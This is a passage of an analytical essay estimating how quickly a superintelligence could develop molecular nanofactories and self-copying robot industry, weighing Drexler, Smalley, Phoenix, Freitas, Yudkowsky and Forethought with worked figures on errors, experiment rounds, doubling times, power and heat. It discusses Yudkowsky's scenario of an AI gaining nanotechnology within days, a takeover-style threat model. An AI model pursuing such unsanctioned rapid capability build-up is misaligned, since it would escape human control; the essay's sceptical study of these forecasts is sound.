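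The arms are short and thick because heat makes everything at this scale shake. A standard formula gives the typical size of the shaking:

σ = √(k_B × T / k)

Here T is the absolute temperature, k is the stiffness of the arm, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A miss of 0.14 nanometres, roughly the distance between two bonded carbon atoms, is seven times as far as the arm usually strays. Along any one direction, it would miss by that much two or three times in a trillion. An arm one-tenth as stiff would do so about 3% of the time. Meeting Drexler's target of one error in a trillion therefore depends heavily on stiffness. The formula also leaves out cases where the molecule arrives in the right place but reacts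 in the wrong way.

If one atom in a trillion were misplaced, almost every small part would be perfect. But a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so about 50 trillion would be out of place. Large products would have to work despite these flaws, which is why Drexler's designs include spare components.

To make something large, small machines would pass parts to bigger machines, which would join them and pass the results to still bigger ones. Drexler calculated that if a car consisted of a thousand pieces, each made of a thousand smaller pieces, and so on, only ten levels of assembly would separate the car from molecules. His proposed desktop factory has ten such stages and would make a one-kilogram product in about an hour. A single arm that placed two atoms a million times a second would need about 800 billion years to do the same, so the first fabricator would be useful mainly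 for helping to make more fabricators.

### The argument for a few days

The best-known short estimate comes from a five-minute talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2007. He imagined an AI that thinks enormously faster than a person and works out how proteins fold. It designs molecules, which an existing laboratory makes to order. The molecules assemble themselves into a biological machine, which builds a second machine, which builds a third, and "a few days later the AI has full-blown molecular nanotechnology". In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) put the time at about a week.

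Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a longer version of the argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by linking smaller molecules called amino acids. Proteins are soft, but they can steer harder materials into place, as they do when bone grows. An engineer could therefore use proteins to make tiny tools from stronger materials, then use those tools to make better ones. The supplement's "best guess" is that a superintelligence could do this, because the task seems to be mostly thinking and the testing need not take very long.

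The two authors also expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people do. At that speed it would get through a year of human thought in 53 minutes, and a week spent waiting for a laboratory result would feel like 190 years. Thinking time practically disappears. The estimate of a few days then rests on four premises:

- The laws of physics allow a fabricator, and every machine on the way to it can be built with the one before.
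- Calculation can replace most experiments.
- Existing laboratories can supply the first tools, and can do so quickly.
- Few attempts fail.

### Whether the physics allows it

Living things already do something similar. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and their population can double in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution can change a design only through small steps that are each useful, while an engineer can change many parts at once. But algae work in water and consist mostly of soft parts, so they don't prove that a dry, rigid machine could build with diamond or metal.

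Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought a molecular manufacturing machine could not work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters between the two men. Smalley had argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control each atom during a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. In his opening letter, Drexler called this a straw man. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need no fingers because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes have no such fingers either.

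Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but objected that enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water. That excludes steel, copper, aluminium and silicon crystals. He added that any enzyme chemistry that worked without water had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together and keep them from meeting by accident, so they would have few chances to react wrongly. He pointed out that chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors without water.

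In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and guiding them takes something very like an enzyme. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

Drexler's argument about water was stronger than Smalley's. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports that he wrote to the same magazine in 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Drexler co-founded Foresight, but the industrial processes he cited are real. Smalley's remark that the list of workable reactions is short is harder to dismiss, because only experiments can show how many work. It also matters for development time, because if only a handful work, a superintelligence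 has to find them first and then design everything around them.

The physicist Richard Jones raised different objections, which the Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) summarises as constant random jostling, strong forces between surfaces, and liquids that behave like syrup at this scale. Drexler's rigid machines could avoid the problem with liquids by working in a vacuum. The usual answer to jostling is stiffness, and the calculation above suggests that a stiff enough arm would work. But the first machines in Yudkowsky's sequence would be made of protein, which is soft, so jostling would be worst at the stage when no stiffer material was available.

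Surface forces make small parts stick together, and designers have to choose surfaces that don't react, which is difficult even on paper. A 2004 computer study of one proposed tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms found that two such tools would fuse if their tips met, and that one could tear hydrogen atoms off another. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on his blog Soft Machines, Jones added that tiny cogs and gears might not keep their shape, because atoms at a surface tend to rearrange. He also credited Drexler's side with using the best available quantum chemistry to design a tool. According to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones considers the rigid machines at least theoretically feasible but not a practical route.

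In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed molecular manufacturing in *Molecular Self-Assembly*. It found that Drexler's arguments use accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It said that the range of reactions, error rates and speeds that such machines could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the best path of research could not be predicted either. The committee also noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. Supporters read the review as a call for experiments, as in Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, which is fair because the committee recommended funding demonstrations.

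The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets. Tsiolkovsky was right about the physics, but engineers took another 41 years to get a rocket into space, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which uses the same example. Nobody has shown that a fabricator breaks a physical law, so it would be rash to call it impossible. But this supports only half of the first premise. Nobody has laid out a sequence of machines that leads from today's laboratories to a fabricator, with each one able to make the next.

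### What laboratories can build so far

The closest thing to a fabricator's arm is the scanning probe, a needle so sharp that its tip can move single atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took 22 hours, or about 38 minutes per atom. Drexler's arm would work roughly two billion times as fast. The xenon atoms held weakly to the metal beneath them and stayed in place only because of the extreme cold.

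Strongly bonded atoms are harder to control, but researchers have made progress with silicon. They coat a flat silicon surface with hydrogen, pull off selected hydrogen atoms with the probe, and let other chemicals react in the gaps. By 2004 Australian scientists had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit quantum processor based on phosphorus atoms placed this way. The processor works and is built with nearly atomic precision, but the equipment that makes it fills a laboratory and can't make anything resembling itself.

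Diamond, the favourite material for fabricators, has been much harder to work with. The physicist Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began trying to do guided chemistry on diamond in 2008. After ten months they had only a few blurry images of the surface, so they switched to silicon. In 2023 Moriarty wrote that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with scanning probes.

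Machines made from biological molecules move much faster. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, and a bacterial ribosome adds around 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein. In 2018 researchers in Munich built a robotic arm out of DNA, about 25 nanometres long, that an electric field could swing to a new position in milliseconds. Chemists have also made a molecule, powered by changes in acidity, that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down. But the DNA arm can't place atoms, and a ribosome makes only proteins. None of these machines has built a better machine out of stronger material, a step Yudkowsky's scenario requires several times.

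A superintelligence might do this work quickly, but people who found the physics convincing have underestimated the work before. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to combat poverty by the 2020s. Freitas and Merkle's project planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but seems to have ended in the early 2010s, before anyone had placed a few carbon atoms on diamond. These forecasts suggest that most of the work remains even once there is a sound design, but they don't refute a forecast about superintelligence, because they assumed mostly human researchers and generous funding.

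### Why experiments take calendar time

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster a task gets done when you add more intelligence to it. More intelligence might enormously speed up proving a theorem but do nothing to speed up an experiment that has to wait for cells to divide. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five limits: experiments that take real time, missing data, inherently complex systems, people who resist or have to be involved, and physical laws.

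Most of these would affect the first fabricator. Its development time is roughly

thinking time / speed of thought + generations × rounds per generation × time per round

where a generation is one machine in the sequence, and a round is a set of tests whose results the AI needs before it can plan the next set. With a very fast AI, the first term is close to zero and the rest doesn't change. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much depends on them.

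| Generations of machines | Rounds of tests for each | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 day | 3 days |
| 3 | 10 | 1 week | 7 months |
| 5 | 20 | 1 week | 2 years |
| 5 | 50 | 2 weeks | 10 years |

Yudkowsky's scenario is close to the top row. It requires every machine to work the first time and every round to take about a day. Just making, purifying and checking a new protein now commonly takes weeks, so existing laboratories would be too slow even if nothing failed. A superintelligence could commission faster laboratories, but someone would have to build them first.

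Calculation could not easily replace the tests. The equations that govern atoms are known, but solving them accurately takes an enormous amount of computing. With one of the most trusted methods, the computing required grows with the seventh power of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms multiplies it by 128. A million times as much computing power would handle only about seven times as many atoms. Less demanding methods can handle many more atoms but can give the wrong answer. In the 2004 study of the carbon-placing tool, the simulated tool failed to leave its atoms behind four times out of five. In a later, more elaborate simulation, it succeeded every time, and without an experiment it is hard to know which result is right.

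A superintelligence might invent much better methods, or choose designs so sturdy that rough calculations are enough. AI has already made one large advance of this kind. Since 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments can, so a large part of the problem that Yudkowsky's imaginary AI had to solve first is already solved. AlphaFold is not a superintelligence, but the fact that nobody has built a fabricator since then shows that predicting the shapes of natural proteins was not the only obstacle.

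Yudkowsky and Soares accept that tests take time. In another supplement to their book, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse only cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour. But they argue that a clever enough mind can also reduce the time spent on tests. It can run many quick tests at once, combine several into one and untangle the results, or build equipment that does the tests faster. It can also skip a test by making a device that works whichever of its theories is true.

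Human engineers use all of these techniques. The supplement's main example of people steadily removing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project, which finished only two years ahead of schedule, in 13 years instead of 15. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better equipment, so progress can speed up a great deal near the end, but that equipment took years to develop. The supplement also cites Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data. He needed one theory to be right, whereas a fabricator needs thousands of parts to work together, and a mistake in any of them can stop the machine.

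One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, raises the same objection, doubting that anyone can be confident there are no ways around his bottlenecks. The commenter is right, and that's a good reason not to treat any row of the table as a minimum. But a forecast of a few days is correct only if the AI finds ways around nearly all of the bottlenecks almost immediately.

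Recent projects give some idea of how much time AI saves in laboratory research. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had proposed an existing eye drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. The project took about two and a half months from idea to finished paper, which is very fast for biology, but people still did the laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for robots to run and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%.

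The second project needed six rounds, averaging about 6,000 reactions each. Automation lets each round run many more reactions, which helps when the AI has thousands of guesses to try, but helps less when the design of one machine depends on whether the previous machine worked. Both projects also used familiar biology with reliable tests, whereas someone developing a fabricator would have to invent many of the tests too. Cutting development from ten years to three days would require a speedup of about 1,200 times, and neither project came close to that speedup.

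Epoch AI notes that hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long a given number of AIs would need to develop a particular technology. It suggests that researchers pick one technology, state what the AIs can do, and work through the steps. Until someone does that for fabricators, the published figures are mostly guesses. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's guess that molecular nanotechnology or something equally advanced would probably come "a year or two" after a vast population of superhuman AIs gets to work. In the table's terms, that is enough time for five generations of machines, with ten to twenty week-long rounds for each. This seems more reasonable than a few days because it leaves time for failures, but it still assumes that a workable sequence of machines exists.

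## How fast nanofactories could multiply

If a working fabricator existed, build-up time would depend on how quickly one machine could become billions. Published nanofactory designs have copying times between about 15 minutes and half a day. Growth that fast would take an enormous amount of power.

The desktop factory Drexler designed in 1992 would weigh about 1 kg and could make 1 kg of products in an hour. Freitas and Merkle note that it could therefore copy itself in about an hour, if it could make all of its own parts. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because much of the factory's speed comes from "mills", conveyor systems in which each station repeats a single chemical step. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, points out that nobody has counted how many different stations a factory would need to do this. Drexler opens *Nanosystems* with the looser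 claim that production systems could double the capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours (quoted in Rintamaki 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*).

Freitas and Merkle also describe an idealised factory that copies itself in about 1,600 seconds. Its smallest machines would have to handle a block one nanometre wide every 100 nanoseconds, ten times as fast as Drexler's arms work. At the arms' pace, the factory would need between four and five hours to copy itself.

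### From one fabricator to one nanofactory

Chris Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, designed a nanofactory without mills, in enough detail to check. Each of its fabricators is a cube 200 nanometres wide. In one cycle it makes one block of about its own size, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Larger machines join eight blocks into one twice as wide. After 19 such steps, the result is a cube 10.5 centimetres wide that weighs up to 4 kg. The product can unfold afterwards, so it can be larger than the factory that made it.

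Joining the blocks takes only seconds, so making the smallest blocks takes up nearly the whole cycle. Phoenix estimates that the cycle takes three hours, based on an earlier fabricator design by Merkle. Merkle calculated 28 hours for a billion atoms, but thought the mechanism could run ten times as fast if it did not rely on pressure pulses travelling through a liquid. He later suggested that 15 minutes might be possible. Phoenix calls his three-hour estimate "plausible, though not defensible", because nobody has a complete fabricator design to time.

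The nanofactory would weigh 9.4 kg and measure about a metre by a metre by 40 centimetres. Making that mass would take two or three cycles. One more cycle would replace blocks spoiled by background radiation, since a factory with about 200 million billion fabricators would always have a few broken ones. The nanofactory could therefore copy itself in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours.

Getting to the first nanofactory takes longer, because each machine has to build one with twice its own capacity:

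- Twelve doublings of two cycles each turn one fabricator into a sheet of 4,096.
- Three more cycles produce the first production module, a unit a few thousandths of a millimetre across with its own computer and spare fabricators.
- Another 44 doublings, at five or six cycles each, lead to a nanofactory of about 18 trillion modules.

These add up to 247 to 291 cycles, which Phoenix rounds to 250 to 300, or about 40 days. The total time is proportional to the cycle time, so it would be about three days with Merkle's 15 minutes and ten months to a year with his original 28 hours.

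Forty days is also a minimum, since it requires every design to work the first time. If each of the roughly 60 different machines in the sequence took an extra day to get working, the total would rise to more than three months. An extra week for each would raise it to about 15 months. Phoenix expects most of the machines to need little new engineering, and argues that such short build times would make fixing mistakes more like correcting software than rebuilding an engine. This is reasonable for the later machines, which mostly repeat the same module, but more doubtful for the first few. Someone would have to connect the original fabricator to wires made of carbon nanotubes and feed it through glass needles about 30 nanometres wide.

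### Why smaller machines copy faster

An arm that is half as long can move at the same speed but only has half as far to go, so it finishes each movement in half the time. A smaller machine therefore handles its own weight in material sooner. Freitas and Merkle looked for this pattern in 126 biological species and nine real or proposed machines, and fitted the formula

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is the copying time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A machine that is ten thousand times heavier takes ten times as long. The formula gives about 53 minutes for something the size of a bacterium, seven months for 1 kg, and ten years for 100 tonnes.

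The formula fits only roughly. NASA's proposed 100-tonne lunar factory was supposed to copy itself in one year, ten times as fast as the formula predicts. Freitas and Merkle name a Lego robot as the clearest exception. It copied itself far faster than its weight would suggest because it only had to assemble a few ready-made parts. They conclude that copying time also depends on how many parts a machine has, how raw its materials are, and how much of the work other equipment does.

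A nanofactory would be another exception. By the formula, a 9.4-kg factory should take about a year to copy itself, but Phoenix estimates half a day. One reason is that its fabricators do the copying, all working at once. A single fabricator is so light that the formula predicts a copying time of only about 22 minutes, so three hours is fairly cautious by this standard. But a dog is also made of small cells that can copy themselves quickly, and it still takes about a year to mature. Freitas and Merkle attribute the slow growth of large animals to the networks that distribute energy and material through their bodies. They think machines could be 10 to 100 times faster than living things of the same size, but would use more power per kilogram. Phoenix's factory would be about 700 times faster. It would need about 200,000 watts, while a 10-kg dog runs on roughly 20.

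The same chapter says, probably by mistake, that machines with a copying time of 1,000 seconds could multiply a millionfold in 200,000 seconds, "~2.5 days". A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which at 1,000 seconds each take only 20,000 seconds, or five and a half hours. The longer total would be right for a copying time of 10,000 seconds, the upper limit in the opening claims of *Nanosystems*.

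### From one nanofactory to one per person

33 doublings of one nanofactory produce about 8.6 billion, slightly more than one for everyone alive. The table assumes that nothing slows the copying.

| Copying time | Millionfold increase (20 doublings) | One per person (33 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 5.6 hours | 9 hours |
| 1 hour | 20 hours | 33 hours |
| 9 hours | 7.5 days | 12 days |
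| 12 hours | 10 days | 17 days |

With Phoenix's design, the whole build-up from the first fabricator would therefore take about eight weeks. Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* similarly forecasts that the doubling time for capital would fall to "mere days or less" and that nanofactories could quickly reach every home, given suitable laws. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, instead assumed that rich countries would introduce nanofactories over 20 years and that the machines could not legally copy themselves.

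In a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler argued that small, free-living replicators are unnecessary as well as dangerous. A nanofactory can stay fixed in place, depend entirely on people for power, chemicals and instructions, and still make another nanofactory. The argument is convincing on safety, because a factory stops without its supply of special chemicals. But someone has to connect each new machine before the next doubling can begin, and the last doubling would add more than four billion nanofactories in about half a day.

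### The power to run them

Phoenix estimates that making 1 kg of product takes about 140 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or up to 250 kWh with cooling. That is more than ten times the energy *E. coli* uses to make the same mass of new bacteria, according to Freitas and Merkle's figure. Since the nanofactory makes 4 kg in three hours, it draws around 200 kilowatts while it runs.

During the last of the 33 doublings, more than four billion nanofactories would together draw about 800 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, so keeping to the two-week schedule would require about forty times the present supply.

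A project with less power would grow exponentially only until it was using all of that power. With 100 gigawatts, about 3% of the world's electricity, it could run 500,000 nanofactories at once. It would reach that number after 19 doublings, or seven to ten days, and would have no power to run more. Phoenix calculates that one gigawatt can produce about 12,000 nanofactories a day if each weighs 8 kg, so 100 gigawatts would produce 1.2 million a day. At that rate, supplying everyone would take almost 19 years.

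Each of these 8-kg nanofactories takes 2,000 kWh to build. Building one for everyone would take about 16,400 terawatt-hours, roughly half of all the electricity the world generates in a year. Phoenix suggests that factories for the whole world could be ready "in a few months". To finish in 100 days, the project would need an average of 6.8 terawatts, about twice the output of all the world's power stations. Existing power stations therefore couldn't meet that schedule, even if the project used all their electricity.

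Nanofactories could build their own solar collectors. Phoenix expects a light collector in a desert to generate as much energy in a few days as was used to make it. If all its output went into making more collectors, the power supply would double about once in each such period, whose length depends on the collector's weight and output. For the thin panels in his 2006 essay, Freitas gives a mass of about 2,900 kg an acre, or 0.72 kg per square metre, and an average output of 12.5 watts per square metre, compared with about 97 watts for Phoenix's desert collector. The table assumes that making each kilogram takes 250 kWh, and its last column shows how long the supply would take to grow from 100 gigawatts to 6.8 terawatts.

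| Mass per square metre | Average output per square metre | Payback period | Time to reach 6.8 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 grams | 97 watts | 3 days | 18 days |
| 720 grams | 97 watts | 11 weeks | 15 months |
| 720 grams | 12.5 watts | 20 months | 10 years |

A payback period of three days, as in the first row, would require a collector that weighs about as much as a thin plastic sheet, including its supports. If engineers can make one that survives desert wind, the whole programme could take a few months. With collectors like those in the middle row, it would take well over a year. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because today's solar panels already average around 40 watts per square metre in very sunny places.

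More efficient nanofactories would ease the power limit more than better panels would. Phoenix calls his own design "extremely wasteful of power" and says that adding mills could cut its energy use by orders of magnitude. Freitas and Merkle cite about 100,000 joules per kilogram for very efficient mills, thousands of times less than Phoenix's design uses. A superintelligence might well design a full set of mills before the first fabricator was running. At one-hundredth of Phoenix's energy use, building a nanofactory for everyone would take about two days' worth of the world's electricity.

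Making the chemicals would then take the most energy. A nanofactory needs energy-rich molecules such as acetylene, and Freitas puts the energy in a kilogram of acetylene at 67 million joules, or about 19 kWh. If chemical plants had to supply all of that energy from electricity, the last twelve-hour doubling would still draw about 50 terawatts, more than twice the world's present energy use. Starting from natural gas or oil would reduce this, because they already contain much of the energy. So a build-up within a few weeks is conceivable with very efficient machines and plentiful feedstock, but Phoenix's design would probably take months at best.

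### Land, heat and feedstock

Land would not be a serious obstacle to a build-up over several months. At 97 watts per square metre, 6.8 terawatts requires about 70,000 square kilometres of collectors, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland. The two-week schedule would need more than 8 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Brazil, to power half a day's production.

Nearly all the power a nanofactory uses becomes heat, while a little stays in the chemical bonds of its products. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimates that human activity could release at most about 1,000 terawatts before it seriously disturbed the climate. This limit, which he calls fairly liberal, would allow about 100 kilowatts for each of ten billion people. The 800 terawatts of the last doubling would be just under this limit, but equally wasteful machines that copied themselves several times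 as fast would exceed it. Desert solar power would add less net heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

Heat can limit self-copying machines more than their copying speed does. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, considers the extreme case of machines that feed on living things and copy themselves every 100 seconds. If nothing held them back, they would turn the planet's plants and animals into more machines in about two hours. Limiting the warming they cause to about 4°C would stretch that to about 20 months. Building one nanofactory per person would involve less than one ten-thousandth of the mass, so the heat would matter only on the fastest schedules.

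Heat would matter more once everyone owned a nanofactory. If all of Phoenix's nanofactories ran at full speed all the time, they would release about 1,600 terawatts of heat. Freitas says people might insist on a much stricter limit of around 10 terawatts. If that limit were shared equally, each person could make about 43 kg of goods a year at 250 kWh per kilogram, or more if the machines became more efficient.

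Carbon is plentiful. Nanofactories for everyone would contain about 66 million tonnes of material, mostly carbon, and Freitas counts 520 billion tonnes of carbon in the atmosphere alone. But a fabricator needs a feedstock of suitable molecules, clean enough not to jam it, and Phoenix's estimate of 12,000 nanofactories a day leaves out the work of making this feedstock.

The cost of feedstock depends on which molecule nanofactories would use, and nobody has chosen one yet. Freitas found that propane cost about $0.90 per kilogram delivered to American homes in 2005, while acetylene cost $18, mainly because it needs special tanks. At those prices, the material for an 8-kg nanofactory would cost about $7 with propane or $144 with acetylene. Phoenix warns that very pure, complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars a gram, and even at $1,000 a gram, 8 kg would cost $8 million. He expects the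 feedstock to be cheaper than that, because a fabricator has to sort and purify its molecules anyway, and small, simple ones are the easiest to sort. Nanofactories could also make miniature chemical plants to produce more feedstock. The first few doublings could probably go ahead even with expensive chemicals, but the last few would need a feedstock industry that handles tens of millions of tonnes.

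### What a nanofactory could make

Phoenix's design builds with carbon and hydrogen, and nearly everything it makes is some form of diamond or graphite. It can still make many products, including motors, computers, tools, water pipes and solar collectors. Diamond is many times stronger than steel, so a product that mainly needs to be strong can weigh much less. Freitas assumes that a car could weigh 200 kg instead of 2,000.

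Drexler's proposal does not cover food, which often takes around half of a very poor household's budget. Protein contains nitrogen and sulphur, and starch and sugar contain oxygen, so a machine designed to stack carbon atoms into stiff crystals can't build any of them. Rintamaki accordingly describes the proposal as a very fast printer for products that people can't eat. In his essay on household nanofactories, however, Freitas assumes that they could make food at perhaps a fifth of its ordinary price. He also observes that food prices have less room to fall than those of other goods, because plants and animals already reproduce themselves and assemble the molecules for the farmer.

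Energy would be a problem even if a nanofactory could make food. Freitas estimates that a person eats about 130 kg of food a year, not counting water. At 250 kWh per kilogram, making that much for everyone would take about 30 terawatts of continuous power, one and a half times the world's present energy use. Making the food would take nearly forty times as much energy as people would get from eating it. Growing crops would make far more sense until nanofactories became much more efficient.

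The cost of electricity also affects which goods would become cheap. Foresight Institute expects manufacturing costs to fall towards "tens of cents per kilogram", and Freitas estimates about $1 per kilogram. His total includes feedstock, the machine, and costs such as taxes and licences, but no separate charge for the machine's power. At his electricity price of $0.10 per kWh, powering Phoenix's nanofactory would add as much as $25 per kilogram. A laptop, which Freitas priced at about $1,000 per kilogram, would still become far cheaper, but a hoe or a cooking pot might not unless the stronger material made it much lighter.

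A household could run its nanofactory slowly to save on wiring. On a 2-kilowatt connection, it would need about three weeks to make 4 kg of products and about six weeks to make another nanofactory. Making the second nanofactory would use about 2,000 kWh, which is more electricity than a person in the poorest countries now uses in several years, so a family there would probably want to make solar panels first.

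Buildings and sewers need far more material than this. Freitas suggests that a diamond house could contain a tenth as much manufactured material as an ordinary one, with water, soil or stone added for weight. The nanofactory could make the walls and the digging tools, but people or robots would have to move the earth.

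## How fast robots and automated factories could multiply

A superintelligence using ordinary robots could start with existing machines and factories. Nanofactories could in theory copy themselves within hours. Robots would multiply more slowly because a robot factory needs steel, motors, chips and buildings from many suppliers.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast robots and automated factories could multiply in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect this growth to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to be slower than that process at first. Physical tasks vary more than mental ones, and data about them costs more to collect. A company that has trained an AI can also run millions of copies of it straight away, but would need years to make millions of robots.

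They divide the explosion into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour:** people do the physical work, and AI tells them how.
- **Fully autonomous robot factories:** robots and other machines replace the people and build more machines.
- **Nanotechnology:** very small machines do the building.

In the robot stage, a network of factories would copy itself as a whole, so no single robot would have to. Some factories would make parts for the machines that make parts for others.

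### People working under AI direction

A worker could wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI watch the job and give instructions. Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would account for a factor of 2, better-run firms for 3, and a larger manual workforce for another 2, as people who lose office jobs to AI take up physical work. These multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

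The factor for workers has the best support. One study of mostly manual jobs implies that the best workers produce 1.6 times the average, and another implies 1.9 times. The factor for firms has weaker support, because the best firms also have better machines and more skilled employees. AI advice can't supply the machines, and the estimate already counts skill in the factor for workers. Doubling the manual workforce would require as many office workers willing to switch as there are manual workers now, and in poor countries most people already do manual work. Without the extra workers, and with a factor of 2 for firms, the gain would be fourfold.

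Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, suggested a gain of five to ten times in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He called this a naive view because it ignores the time needed to build tools for all the newly productive workers. Tools matter for poverty because a farmer with an AI adviser and only a hoe might grow more food, but not ten times more. Still, this stage could raise poor people's earnings, because employers would need billions of manual workers. Shulman expects that demand to disappear once there are nearly as many robots as people.

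### The first robot doubling

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, according to Forethought, but growth has since slowed. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), the industry's trade body, counted five million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the stock doubles in eight years.

If robots built robots, their numbers could grow much faster. Forethought makes two estimates of the first doubling time, both assuming today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to control it.

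The capital method asks how quickly factories produce their own value in new goods:

doubling time = value of machines and buildings / value they add in a year

In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of capital. Dividing the capital by the value added per year gives 2.1 years. (Forethought prints billions instead of trillions, which must be a slip, and inverts the formula in print but divides correctly.) Forethought then reduces this to a year or less, mainly because highly capable AI managers might double or quadruple the output of the same equipment.

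That reduction is optimistic because construction time limits what better management can do. Simple division treats new factories as idle until the doubling is complete. If every new machine started work immediately, growth would compound and the stock would double in 1.4 years. If each factory took a year to build, the doubling time would return to about two years. With that one-year construction time, doubling the equipment's output would cut the doubling time to 15 months, compared with about 12 under simple division. Quadrupling output would cut it to ten months, compared with about six.

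Robots would also add to the capital. Replacing the roughly 13 million US manufacturing workers with $100,000 robots would cost $1.3 trillion, about a quarter of the existing $5.4 trillion in capital. Forethought expects round-the-clock work to more than make up for this. That is plausible for many plants, but steelworks and chip plants already run all night. The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on.

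The capital method also assumes that all output goes into further growth. An industry that did this would produce no food, clothing or housing. If half its output went to consumers, the doubling time would roughly double.

The payback method measures how long a robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

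But today's robot price spreads the cost of the factory over about ten years of production. If the industry has to build a new factory for every doubling, it must recover that cost within a single doubling time. With a doubling time of T years, and a share s of the robot's price going to factories, the condition is

$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − s + s × 10/T)

Forethought doesn't say how large this share is, but the result isn't very sensitive to it.

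| Share of the price that pays for factories | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
| 50% | 19 months |
| 100% | 24 months |

Forethought settles on one to two years, because building factories in weeks would be extremely expensive. It then halves this estimate, assuming that half of a robot's cost is human mental work that AI could do. The original range looks reasonable, but the halving is a guess. It may also count the benefit of AI twice, since the robot's assumed productivity already comes from very good AI control.

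Wear matters less when robots multiply quickly, because most of them are new. If robots last three years and their number doubles every year, only one in eight is old enough to need replacing.

A deeper problem with the payback method is that it values the robot's work at American wages. Those wages are high because workers are scarce, and a billion robots would end the scarcity. Shulman similarly separates a robot's financial return from its physical return, which is how much new equipment it can help make. The capital method comes closer to measuring the physical return, and Forethought gives that method more weight.

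The note's main text puts the first doubling at about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years while demand was high. One to three years seems a fairer range than one year or less.

### How learning would shorten later doublings

Goods usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, following a learning curve in which unit cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forethought assumes that robots multiply twice as fast when they cost half as much to make.

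Suppose the first doubling takes T, and the doubling time halves after every k doublings. The total time is then

kT + kT/2 + kT/4 + …

which never exceeds 2kT, however many doublings there are. The table uses a first doubling time of one year. If it were two years, all the times would be twice as long.

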